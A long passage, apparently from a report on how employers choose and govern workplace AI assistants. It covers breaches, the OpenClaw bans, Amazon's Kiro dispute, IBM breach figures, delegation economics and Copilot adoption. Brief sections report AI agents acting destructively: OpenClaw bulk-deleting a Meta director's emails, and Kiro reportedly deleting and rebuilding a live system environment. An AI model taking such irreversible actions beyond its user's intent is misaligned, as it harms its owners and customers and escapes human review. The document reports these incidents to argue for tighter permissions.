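A company with a written limit on storage could have settled the matter on the first day by checking the new model's terms against the limit. But a company that refuses all storage may have to do without some of the most capable models. Anthropic gave safety monitoring as its reason for keeping the data, and a provider that deletes everything immediately has no records to check when it discovers that somebody has misused the model.

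### Apps with standing access

An app that a worker connects to a work account keeps its access until somebody removes it. If an attacker breaks into the app's maker, the attacker can gain that access. This happened in 2026 to Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other businesses.

Vercel (2026) traced its breach to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that an employee used. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the start of the attack to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February. The attacker used the compromised tool to take over the employee's Google work account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then reached internal systems. There the attacker read settings that customers had stored with Vercel, which can include passwords and keys to other services. Vercel found no sign that anyone had tampered with the software it publishes.

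The affected customers had to replace their keys. Vercel warned them that deleting their projects or accounts would not be enough, because a stolen key still works elsewhere. Vercel first identified a limited group of customers and later found a few more affected accounts. It disclosed the incident in April and closed it on 16 October. The compromise of Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users at many organizations, not just Vercel.

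Vercel has not said whether it had approved the tool, so this may not be a case of shadow AI. Approval could have helped only if the reviewer had checked what the app could access. The employee may have done nothing careless on the day of the attack, because the weakness lay in access granted earlier and in another company's security. The useful limit is therefore on connections to work accounts. An administrator approves each app's connection, grants only the access the app needs, and sets an end date. Customers' settings also mattered, because the attacker read values that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel has since strengthened the defaults.

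Connecting apps this way takes time, and slow approval is one reason workers turn to unapproved tools. A company can shorten the wait by automatically approving narrow requests, such as read access to one folder for a month, and saving human review for requests that cover mailboxes or whole drives.

### Agents that act with a worker's permissions

OpenClaw is free software that people install on their own computers to run a personal AI agent. It spread quickly in early 2026, first as Clawdbot, and employers began to ban it within weeks. Jason Grad, who runs a technology start-up, warned his 20 employees that it was unvetted and told them to keep it off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes both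 examples from a Wired report.

The South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned OpenClaw too, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). That AI-generated summary also mentions incidents of data exposure. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned employees against installing it on office devices.

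Most of these bans were precautions, but some harm had occurred. Palazzolo describes how OpenClaw started deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta. Yue works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, but her expertise did not prevent the accident. An agent that can delete one message for its owner can usually delete a thousand, and it works faster than the owner can read.

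Grad's instruction is better designed than a plain ban. It kept the agent off company machines and accounts, which removed nearly every way it could hurt the company, but employees could still try it at home on their own email. If he worded it to apply to any unvetted agent, it would also cover the next one.

### When the approved tool is the one that fails

Approval shows only that somebody has looked at a tool, so it may give little protection. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal for 80% of developers to use Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, every week and tracked who did. Yet the company's AI tools reportedly caused a 13-hour AWS outage.

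In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's cloud business had suffered at least two outages in December involving its own AI tools. In the longer one, according to The Standard, engineers let the AI agent Kiro change a system that customers used, and it deleted and rebuilt the system's environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that, according to the Financial Times's sources, the tools had the same permissions as the workers using them and their changes skipped the usual approval.

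Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same could happen with any developer tool or with a manual change. It said the event affected one service in one region, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It called the claim of a second outage entirely false. It did not deny that Kiro had made the change. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which customers use.

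Amazon may be right about the cause, which would strengthen its case for better limits on permissions. An engineer with too much access might never type the command that deletes a live system, or might pause before running it. An agent with the same access can run that command while carrying out a reasonable request. Peer review restores the pause, whether the company or the engineer picked the agent.

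The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours, and Fortune (2026) cites more than 22,000 user reports on an outage-tracking site. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document Amazon staff prepared for a meeting on the failures. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and the later one did not.

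Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems, which let one team's mistake spread further than it should have, and updated its internal guidance.

Both sides' evidence has gaps. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff deleted the reference to AI because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. A list of outages involving AI also does not show that AI makes outages more likely. If four in five developers use an AI tool every week, AI will be involved in many outages even if it causes none. To settle the question, Amazon would have to compare failure rates for changes made with and without AI, allowing for how risky each change was. Quinn (2026) sharply criticizes Amazon's replies in *2 Ways to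 Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, but even he doubts that the outages were unusual for a large company.

In the wiki incident, nobody checked the assistant's wrong output. Like the consultants with GPT-4, Amazon's engineer had an answer that looked right, but its source, though real, was outdated. An employer can reduce this risk by requiring the assistant to show which document it relied on and the date of the last update. It is more reliable to assign someone in advance to check output before it reaches a customer or a live system, and to give that person time to do so. Roytburg reports that Dave Treadwell, the Amazon executive in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to its most critical changes. Amazon, however, denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

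### Work that leaves no record

A company sometimes has to show how it reached a decision. If a customer disputes a refused claim, the company may need the file, the question an employee asked an assistant, and the assistant's answer. If the employee used a private account, the company has only what the employee chose to save.

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) explains that prompts, outputs and agents' logs can count as business records or as evidence in a lawsuit, depending on their content and who controls them. When a company expects to be sued, its lawyers order staff to preserve relevant documents, but the order cannot cover systems the lawyers don't know about. Employees who leave the company also take their private accounts with them.

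A company can follow both a rule that it must keep a record of chats and a rule that the provider must not, by asking the provider to delete the text and storing its own copy under its own security and deletion dates. That copy could also leak, so the company should not keep every chat forever. A few months is enough for most uses, but the company should keep records of decisions about named customers longer. As with security logs, people who write performance reviews should not have access to the copies.

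### When everyone has the same model

A company that assigns one model to everybody exposes them all to the same faults. Suppose a model misreads one kind of contract clause. If all 100 lawyers at a firm use it, they will all get the same wrong reading, and a lawyer who asks a colleague for a second opinion may well hear the same mistake. If the lawyers are spread evenly over four models and only one has the fault, 25 will get the wrong reading, and their colleagues will probably disagree with them. Using four models may not reduce the total number of errors, because each will have its own faults, but people are more likely to notice the errors.

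Using different models helps most when one checks another's work. Suppose model A is wrong on 5% of documents, or 500 in 10,000. If A checks its own work, it may miss nearly all of these mistakes. Suppose model B is also wrong on 5% of documents, but errs independently of A. If B checks A's work, it will miss only about 25 of the mistakes. But real models learn from much the same public text, so their mistakes overlap. If B shares half of A's mistakes, it will miss about 250, which is still a large improvement.

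A model can also become unavailable. When GitHub suspended Fable 5 in Copilot, developers who relied on it lost access the same day, but those who were used to another model could keep working.

Using more outside suppliers, however, makes a break-in more likely. If each supplier has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, a company with five suppliers has about a 4.9% chance of being affected. Each break-in would expose fewer employees, but at Vercel one employee's account was enough to affect the company. A company can get much of the benefit of variety without the added risk by buying one well-protected product that offers models from several makers. It must still check each model's storage terms, because the product may send employees' text to the model's maker, as happened with Fable 5.

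### What IBM's breach figures can support

IBM publishes the best-known estimate of what shadow AI costs in a yearly report. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews. The latest report covers 602 organizations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). According to ComplexDiscovery, 43% of them reported a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% the year before. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

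The obvious comparison, a gap of $400,000, is too small, because the overall average includes the shadow AI breaches. If both averages cover the same breaches and the other 57% cost *x* million dollars on average, then

4.99 = 0.43 × 5.39 + 0.57 × *x*, so *x* ≈ 4.69.

Breaches involving shadow AI therefore cost about $700,000 (15%) more than the others. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) compares the $5.39 million with $4.63 million, but the second figure is the previous year's cost for the same kind of breach, so the difference is a rise over time, not the added cost of shadow AI.

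The 2025 report's estimate of the added cost of shadow AI depends on the comparison. It is $200,000 relative to the average breach, and $670,000 when organizations with a lot of shadow AI are compared with those that have little or none. One of the report's charts also uses $4.88 million as the average cost of a breach, although the report gives that year's average as $4.44 million.

These numbers are estimates by insiders, not figures from the accounts. Ponemon's interviewers ask people who know about a breach to place its costs on a scale, then add up four kinds of cost: detecting the breach, notifying people, responding afterwards and losing business. IBM stated in 2025 that margins of error cannot be calculated because the sample is not scientific, and that it had not tested whether organizations that declined to take part differed from those that did. The study also leaves out very small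 and very large breaches.

Even with a perfect sample, the extra 15% might not come from shadow AI. A bank with 100,000 staff is more likely than a firm of 500 to have someone using an unapproved tool, and it probably pays more for any breach. IBM looks at each factor separately, so it cannot remove such differences. In 2025 IBM asked whether the organization had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, and an organization could answer yes even if the tool had not caused the breach whose cost it reported. The rise from 20% to 43% may reflect more use, more awareness or a different set of organizations, since the researchers recruit a new sample each year. IBM also sells security products, which gives it an interest in a high number.

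Every organization in IBM's study had a breach, so the study cannot show how much shadow AI raises the chance of one, which is the number an employer most needs. The data are compatible with shadow AI raising a company's yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 3% or from 2% to 10%. If a breach costs $5 million, the first increase costs the company an expected $50,000 a year and the second costs $400,000.

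The report is more useful for identifying weak points, including those in approved AI. More than a fifth of the organizations reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised connections or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that 92% of the organizations whose AI models were attacked had not properly controlled who could use them. An employer could fix those access controls whichever assistant its workers prefer.

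### Whether bans drive use underground

Opponents of bans often say that workers will hide their use of banned tools. Adversa AI, which sells AI security, wrote of OpenClaw that shadow AI "guarantees your people will find a way around the ban". Its prediction that a banned agent will come back under another name is a better argument, because a ban on one product doesn't cover its successors.

Many workers ignore bans, as PagerDuty's survey found. But the survey cannot show that bans increase hidden use, because it did not compare the rule-breakers with similar workers whose employers had no ban. Some of the rule-breakers would have hidden their use even without a ban.

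A ban can increase hidden use and still reduce the overall risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people in a company use a chatbot openly and 100 use one secretly. After a ban, 200 use one secretly and nobody uses one openly, so secret use doubles but total use falls by two thirds. Suppose also that a secret user is *r* times as risky as an open one, because nobody can correct their mistakes or check the provider's terms. The risk was 500 + 100*r* before the ban and is 200*r* after it, so the ban reduces risk as long as *r* is below 5. This calculation leaves out the chatbot's help with work, which the company also loses. An employer could estimate the change in hidden use by running a list experiment before and after a ban, ideally with the ban starting later in some departments than in others.

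How easily workers can get round a ban depends on the kind of assistant. IT staff can stop people from installing an agent on a work laptop or connecting one to a work mailbox, and an employee who runs one at home on personal email puts the employer at little risk. IT staff can't stop someone from photographing a document and sending it to a chatbot from a phone. A ban on agents that touch company systems can therefore largely succeed, but a ban on chatbots relies on workers' cooperation, which is more likely if they have something else to use. Microsoft's staff had other models when they lost Fable 5, so they had less reason to use a banned one secretly.

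### Sorting uses by data and power to act

The employer can base its limits for each use on how sensitive the data is and what the assistant can do on its own. It should judge both by what the assistant's permissions allow, whatever the worker intends. An assistant that summarizes one newsletter but can open the whole mailbox should be rated by the most sensitive message in the mailbox. An agent that may delete files belongs in the last column of the table below even if nobody has asked it to delete any.

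A press officer doesn't need permission to paste a published press release into a chatbot for translation. An AI note-taker connected to a work calendar needs IT's approval, since the calendar may show which clients the company is trying to win. An agent that can change a live payment system is in the strictest cell. The five countries' cyber agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule it out. A hospital or a bank may need to set some of these limits differently, because the law already sets some of them.

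| Data the assistant can reach | It only answers | It reads work accounts or files by itself | It sends, changes or deletes things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or harmless, such as published text and made-up examples | The worker decides and may use any assistant | The worker picks the assistant, and IT approves the connection | The team leader decides, once IT has separated the agent from live systems |
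| Internal, such as drafts, plans and ordinary email | The worker picks any assistant whose storage terms the organization has accepted | IT approves the app, what it may read and when its access ends | The department that owns the system sets the permissions, and a named person approves each change that nobody can undo |
| Confidential, such as customer records, health data and unreleased products | The organization approves the assistants, the department that holds the data decides which records may go in, and the worker picks from what remains | The security team and the department that holds the data decide together, one app at a time | Nobody may do this by default. A senior executive can allow an exception in writing, with a second person checking each action |

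## Deciding between one assistant, a menu and free choice

Safety limits rule out some assistants but seldom leave only one. An employer that has decided which products may handle customer records can still buy one of them for everybody, offer several, or let workers find their own. Economists have studied this kind of decision, which they call delegation, since the 1970s. They mostly considered investment budgets, but a worker asking for a more expensive chatbot is in much the same position as a division manager asking for a bigger factory.

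### The simplest case

In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) place every possible decision on a line. For AI, the line could run from the cheapest assistant to the most powerful and expensive one. For each worker, one point on it, *θ*, is best for the firm. The worker knows *θ*, but the firm knows only how the values are distributed across its workers. The worker prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is the gap between the worker's aims and the firm's. The gap is probably positive here, because the worker doesn't pay for the assistant. The firm's loss is the square of the distance between *θ* and the assistant the worker uses, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

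If workers choose, each picks *θ* + *b* and the firm loses *b*² every time. If the firm assigns one assistant to everybody, its best pick is the average *θ*, and its average loss is the variance of *θ*, which is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the gap *b* is 2 and the standard deviation is 3. The firm loses 4 if workers choose and an average of 9 if it assigns, so it should let workers choose. If the staff all did similar work and the standard deviation were 1, the firm would lose an average of only 1 by assigning, so it should assign.

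The employer could also ask workers what they need and then decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that letting workers decide is better for the employer than asking them, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the employer's uncertainty. A worker who expects the employer to trim a request has a reason to exaggerate it, so the employer learns less than it would if their aims matched.

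These models assume that the worker knows *θ* exactly, which is optimistic, since programmers have misjudged whether AI was helping them at all. If workers also make random errors with a standard deviation of *e*, the average loss from free choice is *b*² + *e*². With *b* = 2 and *e* = 2.5, that is 4 + 6.25 = 10.25, which is worse than the loss of 9 from assignment. The case for worker choice therefore depends on workers' errors as much as on their motives, and an employer can reduce the errors by letting them try the assistants first.

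### Why a limited choice can beat both

An employer can also limit the options and let the worker choose among them. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a boss who commits to a set of permitted decisions and lets the subordinate pick one. When the two parties' aims are close enough, the best set is an unbroken range, such as every assistant up to a certain price.

In the example, suppose workers' needs are spread evenly from 0 to 10.4, which gives the same standard deviation of 3. Under free choice, a worker with a need of 10 would pick 12, which is more than any worker needs. If the firm caps the choice at 8.4, the cap doesn't affect workers with needs below 6.4, and the firm still loses 4 on each. The other 38% all take 8.4, which is the average of what they need, and the firm's average loss on them falls to 1.3. The firm's overall loss is about 3, compared with 4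 under free choice and 9 under assignment. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) show that complete freedom is never the best arrangement in a model of this kind.

They also show that an employer does best to ignore requests and give everyone the same assistant when most workers need little, a few need a lot, and everybody wants much more than they need.

A short menu of separate options suits an employer that workers don't trust to keep its word. If a worker reveals exactly what they need, the employer will be tempted to supply only that instead of the better tool it promised. When the menu has only three items, a worker's choice reveals less, so the employer has less information to exploit. Alonso and Matouschek's example is a dean who lets a department hire two junior professors or one senior one, but nothing in between.

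The example so far counts only the firm's losses. Suppose one worker in ten would pick an assistant that exposes customers' data, adding a loss of 60 on the same scale. The average loss under free choice is then 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 10, which is worse than the 9 from assigning everyone a safe assistant. If the employer bans the dangerous products and lets people choose among the rest, the loss is still 4 for nine workers in ten. The tenth has to settle for a safe assistant that fits badly, with a loss of, say, 9. The average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5, about half the loss from either free choice or assignment.

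Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested limited choice in a laboratory game. A manager has three projects, A, B and C, and only the worker knows which of four situations they are in. In three of them, both want the same project. In the fourth, the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise. If the chance of conflict is 40%, the manager's expected payoff is 60 from letting the worker choose freely, 64 from imposing A and 70 from offering A or B. Compared with free choice, removing C lowers the expected payoff by 18 because of the situation where both want C, but raises it by 28 because of the conflict.

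Managers in the experiment tightened the limits as conflict became more likely. But many kept the decision and asked the worker for advice, which was better than the simplest theories predicted. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when they didn't. A staff survey may therefore be quite reliable on which assistant handles footnotes and less reliable on whether everyone needs the premium plan. However, the workers in the experiment knew the situation for certain, while staff answering a survey can be honest but mistaken.

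### Keeping the right to overrule

Workers rarely start out knowing which assistant suits them, and finding out takes effort. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) ask who will make that effort when the boss can overrule the result. In an invented example, a worker gains 100 from their favourite assistant and 60 from the IT department's. IT works out its favourite half the time, and the worker gains nothing if neither side knows its favourite.

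If IT decides, a worker who has researched the tools gets 60 half the time and 100 otherwise, or 80 on average. Without research, the worker gets 30, so research is worth 50. If workers decide for themselves, those who have done the research always get 100. Those who haven't follow IT's suggestion, if there is one, and again get 30, so research is worth 70. Letting workers decide therefore makes them more likely to learn about the tools, but IT can no longer insist on the one it prefers.

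Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with too much to do approves what subordinates propose, because choosing an alternative they know little about could be worse. An IT department with two reviewers and 400 requests may be in that position. If it approves nearly everything unread, workers effectively have free choice, though they must still submit a request, and the company mistakenly believes that someone has checked the products.

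Dessein found that a boss who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives it up, except where the conflict of interest is extreme. Conflicts over customer data, unlike those over price or taste, come close to that exception because a worker bears so little of the loss if the data is mishandled. An employer that offers a default with exceptions could therefore review requests closely when they involve sensitive data and approve the rest automatically up to a spending limit.

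### What deciding is worth in itself

People also value making the decision itself, apart from what they get out of it. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite laboratory experiments that try to measure this preference, and one by Falk and Kosfeld in which some workers disliked being restricted and punished the manager for it. An employer that ignores this preference will underestimate what a menu is worth to its staff. The employer might see the benefit in lower turnover or less hidden use of other tools rather than in output.

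Managers enjoy deciding too. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, model firms in which everyone gets a private benefit from making decisions. As a result, subordinates make more biased choices, and bosses may refuse to delegate even when they know too little to decide well. So an executive's preference for one standard assistant deserves as much suspicion as a worker's preference for their own.

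### From choosing tasks to choosing tools

Research on self-selection in organizations is mostly about people choosing their tasks, as in companies that let employees join any project they like. In *Division of Labor Through Self-Selection*, Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2021) simulated 50 workers and 50 tasks a thousand times under two procedures. In one, a manager immediately filled each vacancy with the best person available. In the other, each worker took the task they were best at, regardless of what anyone else had picked.

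The workers' own choices won only when all the tasks were visible from the start, workers became available at unpredictable times, each worker was very good at only a few tasks, and the tasks were independent of one another. In that case the manager filled jobs too early, which blocked better candidates who became available later. Workers choosing for themselves sometimes picked the same task and left others undone. Since each worker's best task was random, the chance that nobody picked a given task was 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which is the share of tasks left undone in the simulation. About a quarter of the tasks had more than one person on them.

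This weakness mostly disappears when workers choose tools. Forty people can use the same assistant without getting in each other's way, and an assistant that nobody picks costs little if the firm pays only for the licences it issues. One disagreement in this research also matters less here. Ketkar and Workiewicz (2022) found that self-selection works better when people are scarce relative to opportunities, while Raveendran and colleagues found that a surplus of people helps because fewer tasks are left undone. Neither effect has an obvious counterpart in choosing software.

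Self-selection also loses one advantage when workers choose chatbots instead of tasks. When Raveendran and colleagues made everyone's view of workers' skills moderately inaccurate, results suffered more if a manager assigned the tasks than if workers chose their own, because when one worker overlooked a task, another often picked it up. Workers don't make up for a colleague's poor choice of chatbot in this way.

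The simulation's finding about interdependence does carry over to assistants. The manager's procedure did better relative to the alternatives as tasks came to depend on one another, and an accounts team that passes a half-finished spreadsheet between six people has a similar reason to use one assistant. The study's assumption that people like doing what they are good at carries over worst. The World Economic Forum's *What happens when employees choose their own work?* (2022), which presents the study to managers, acknowledges this assumption. It is plausible for tasks, since people tend to enjoy what goes well, but doubtful for assistants. The UCLA physicians felt no less relief with DAX, which saved almost no time, than with Nabla.

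### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon's dispute with its engineers shows what happens when the employer also sells the tool. Amazon released Kiro in July 2025, and Reuters reported that the November memo favouring it left in place the outside tools engineers already used. By February 2026, about 1,500 employees had backed a request in an internal forum for Amazon to adopt Claude Code formally, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. Some pointed out that Amazon expected them to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, its cloud platform for AI models, but didn't let them use Claude Code freely themselves.

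Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, with Amazon's own software around them, so the engineers were asking for a different product more than a different model. According to Villpress, Amazon replied that it had not banned Claude Code outright and that it preferred Kiro for performance and security reasons.

Neither side's numbers measure how well the work went. The 1,500 supporters chose to speak up, so their number shows that many engineers felt strongly, but not what the typical engineer wanted. Amazon said that about 70% of its software engineers used Kiro, but it also had a target for weekly use and required approval for the main alternative, so a high figure was likely whatever the engineers thought of the tool. *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) quotes a developer in New York who said in March that she spent much of her time correcting or undoing Kiro's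 code, and that many colleagues did not feel much faster. One developer's complaint doesn't settle the matter or show that Claude Code would have made fewer mistakes.

In May 2026 Amazon opened Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to its staff, running them through its own cloud. Running them there answers part of the security objection, because Amazon could offer the outside products and still control where they ran. A spokesperson said that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83% of engineers were using it, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. An engineer who uses Kiro for small fixes and Claude Code for everything difficult would count towards that 83%.

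Amazon had a reason to assign Kiro that most employers lack. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, attributes the restriction to Amazon wanting to improve Kiro, which fits what the memo told engineers about their feedback. In the worked example, assignment cost 9 and free choice cost 4. If having every engineer on Kiro were worth 6 to Amazon in bug reports and later sales, assignment would have a net cost of 3, making it the better decision for Amazon. The engineers' work would still suffer just as much. A bank that copied the policy would bear the full cost of 9 because it would gain nothing from the bug reports.

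Even a company that sells an assistant gains only so much from requiring its staff to use it. Engineers with no alternative can report where Kiro fails, but not whether a rival does better on the same job. Customers may also notice the restriction. One employee wrote that customers would ask why they should trust a tool Amazon had not approved for its own staff. Now that engineers have all three tools, Amazon can see which jobs they use the other two for, which is probably more useful to Kiro's designers than a usage rate. When an employer buys its software and the person choosing the assistant also gains from selling it, somebody else should test it against a rival before it becomes the default.

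### Building a menu

A menu can list separate products, as the US Senate's does, each with its own interface, contract and habits to learn. It can also offer several models inside one product, as GitHub Copilot does for programmers. Some organizations do the same for general office work through an internal portal, where workers log in with a company account and choose which model answers each question.

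With a portal, the organization can keep its own record of chats, screen what people paste in, and change models without retraining anyone. It can also compare models with their names hidden, as Synology did. But workers choose only the model. A portal would not have satisfied Amazon's engineers, who already had Claude inside Kiro and wanted the software that Anthropic builds around it. As agents take over more of the work, that software will probably matter more, because it determines what the agent can open, how it checks its own work and when it stops to ask.

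A short menu provides most of the benefit of a long one. Go back to the line, and assume for simplicity that workers' aims match the firm's and that each worker correctly picks the closest option. One assistant in the middle leaves an average loss of 9. With *n* assistants spread evenly along the line, the loss is 9 ÷ *n*²:

| Assistants on the menu | Average loss | Saved by the last one added |
|---|---|---|
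| 1 | 9 | |
| 2 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If reviewing and supporting another product costs the equivalent of 0.5 per worker, the firm should stop at three products. Three nearly identical chatbots would be much less useful than the table indicates, because they sit at almost the same point on the line. A general chatbot, a coding agent and a tool built for legal documents would be much farther apart.

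### What each arrangement costs to run

The choice depends on cost as well as fit. A hypothetical firm with 1,000 office workers would pay $240,000 a year to give everyone the same assistant at $20 a month per person. Reviewing the product's security and storage terms would add $30,000 a year, and training and support would add $50,000, for a total of $320,000.

The firm could instead offer three products and give each worker a licence for one. It would lose its volume discount and pay $25 a month per licence, or $300,000 a year. Three security reviews would cost $90,000, and supporting two more products would raise the support bill to $100,000. The total is $490,000, which is $170 more per worker. If an hour of work costs the firm $50, the menu pays for itself when it saves each worker 3.4 hours a year, or slightly less than a minute per working day. In the invented trial described earlier,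 choice saved two minutes a day in one version and lost two in the other. At this size, whether workers choose well matters more than what the licences cost.

A firm of 50 people has much the same review and support costs, spread over far fewer people. The same menu would cost it about $2,260 more per worker each year, so each worker would have to save about 12 minutes a day to cover that. A firm that small should probably assign one product, perhaps one that includes several models, unless a second product clearly does a job the first cannot.

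Free choice is cheap only if the products don't need reviews. If the 1,000 workers choose 25 different products and each product needs a review, the reviews alone cost $750,000 a year. The firm will be tempted to skip them, but that is safe only when the data is harmless.

Assigning one assistant to everybody can also be more expensive than it looks, because the firm pays for licences that go unused. If only 400 of the 1,000 workers use the assigned assistant, the firm pays $600 a year per user. Issuing licences on request to those 400 would cost $120,000 instead of $240,000, even at the higher price of $300 each. A menu on request may therefore cost less than one assistant for everybody, but the saving disappears if the request form deters workers who would have benefited.

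A firm that buys 1,000 seats from one supplier can ask for a discount, but the supplier knows that leaving would be awkward. If moving to a rival costs $100 per person in lost time, the supplier can raise its yearly price per person by nearly that much before leaving pays off within a year. A firm whose staff already know two products gives up some of the discount, but it can move people more cheaply, so its threat to leave is more believable.

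| | One assistant | Menu of products | Portal with several models | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Largest discount, many unused seats | Smaller discount, fewer unused seats if issued on request | Often a charge for use, so heavy users can be expensive | Workers claim expenses or pay themselves |
| Security review | One product | Each product | The portal, plus each model's storage terms | Impossible to keep up with, so limit it to harmless data |
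| Training and support | One course, one help desk | Extra courses, and support staff who know several products | One course on the portal, short notes on models | Colleagues help each other |
| Bargaining power | Large order, weak threat to leave | Smaller orders, stronger threat to leave | Easy to change models, harder to leave the portal | Almost none |
| Sharing work | Easy | Awkward between users of different products | Easy | Hardest |

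When colleagues use different assistants, the problem managers most easily overlook is that set-ups are hard to share. Anyone can email a finished summary, whichever assistant wrote it, but saved instructions, shared project folders and agents configured for one product usually don't transfer to another. In a team of ten where six people use assistant A and four use B, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of colleagues use different products, so more than half can't simply pass on a set-up that works.

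A team can avoid this by choosing together. Dessein identified cases in which a boss does best by handing the decision to an intermediary, and a team leader is a natural candidate because their aims lie between the worker's and the firm's. Suppose the gap between the leader's aims and the firm's is 1, compared with 2 for the worker, and what the leader doesn't know about each person's work has a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected loss is then 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 if the leader chooses and 2² = 4 under free choice, before counting the benefit of shared set-ups. The advantage disappears if the team's members do very different jobs, because one product then has to suit all of them.

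The organization can keep other decisions for itself. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that a boss can gain by sharing control with a subordinate when two activities are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, but never when they are substitutes. Choosing an assistant and deciding what data it may read look complementary, since a better assistant makes more use of the data. A team could reasonably choose the product while IT sets its access. Two rival chatbots for the same job are substitutes, so if a department controls the budget for one and IT controls the budget for the other, both will probably make inflated claims.

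A large employer with no trial results of its own could reasonably start with one default assistant that offers a few models, and add a second product when a team can show, on a handful of real files, that the default does a particular task badly. It should let people use any assistant they like on harmless text, where a poor choice wastes only their own time and they may discover the tool the firm should buy next.

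## Introducing the assistant and giving workers a say

After an employer buys a default assistant, workers still have to start using it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomized trial of simply handing out licences. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms gave a random half of 7,137 office workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts AI inside the email, meeting and word-processing programs they already used. The firms maintained this difference in access for six months and didn't require anyone to use Copilot for particular tasks.

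### What a licence does by itself

More than 90% of the workers with a licence tried Copilot, but the average worker with a licence used it in only 41% of the weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% when the licences arrived and settled at about 37% by the last two months.

The firms differed far more than this average suggests. Workers with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. If both paid the same price, the first paid about twelve times as much for each week of use. All 66 firms had wanted the product early enough to join a trial, so ordinary buyers may differ even more. The firm a person worked for explained 26% of the variation in use, while the time they had previously spent on email, meetings and documents explained 12%. Dillon and colleagues couldn't see what the high-use firms did differently, but they suspect training and management.

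Before the trial, these workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours on average, including people who didn't use it. Dillon and colleagues estimate that those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. That estimate assumes that only these heavier users, about 36% of the group (1.3 ÷ 3.6), saved time. If lighter users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high. A later version of the paper estimates that people who used Copilot in the second half of the trial, about 80% of those with a licence, saved an average of two hours a week.

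Workers used Copilot most in video meetings, yet they spent as much time in meetings as before. A worker can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone, but she needs everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The median worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. An employer that scatters licences across departments should therefore expect most of the benefit in work that people do alone.

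Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although they had full discretion over the results. The bigger limitation is that they measured time from software logs and never saw the content of the work, so they can't tell whether the emails were good. The trial also covers Copilot's first year on sale, and the product has changed a lot since.

### What encouragement adds

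Besides buying a licence, employers can encourage workers to use chatbots, allow it or ban it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. About 43% had employers that encouraged chatbot use, 21% had employers that allowed it, and 6% had employers that banned it.

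| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Offered training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose from 7% of workers where the employer did nothing to 18% with encouragement alone and 28% with all three measures. Encouragement costs almost nothing, yet daily use was higher with encouragement alone than with a company chatbot and no encouragement. Perhaps workers without clear permission from their employer assume that AI might not be allowed.

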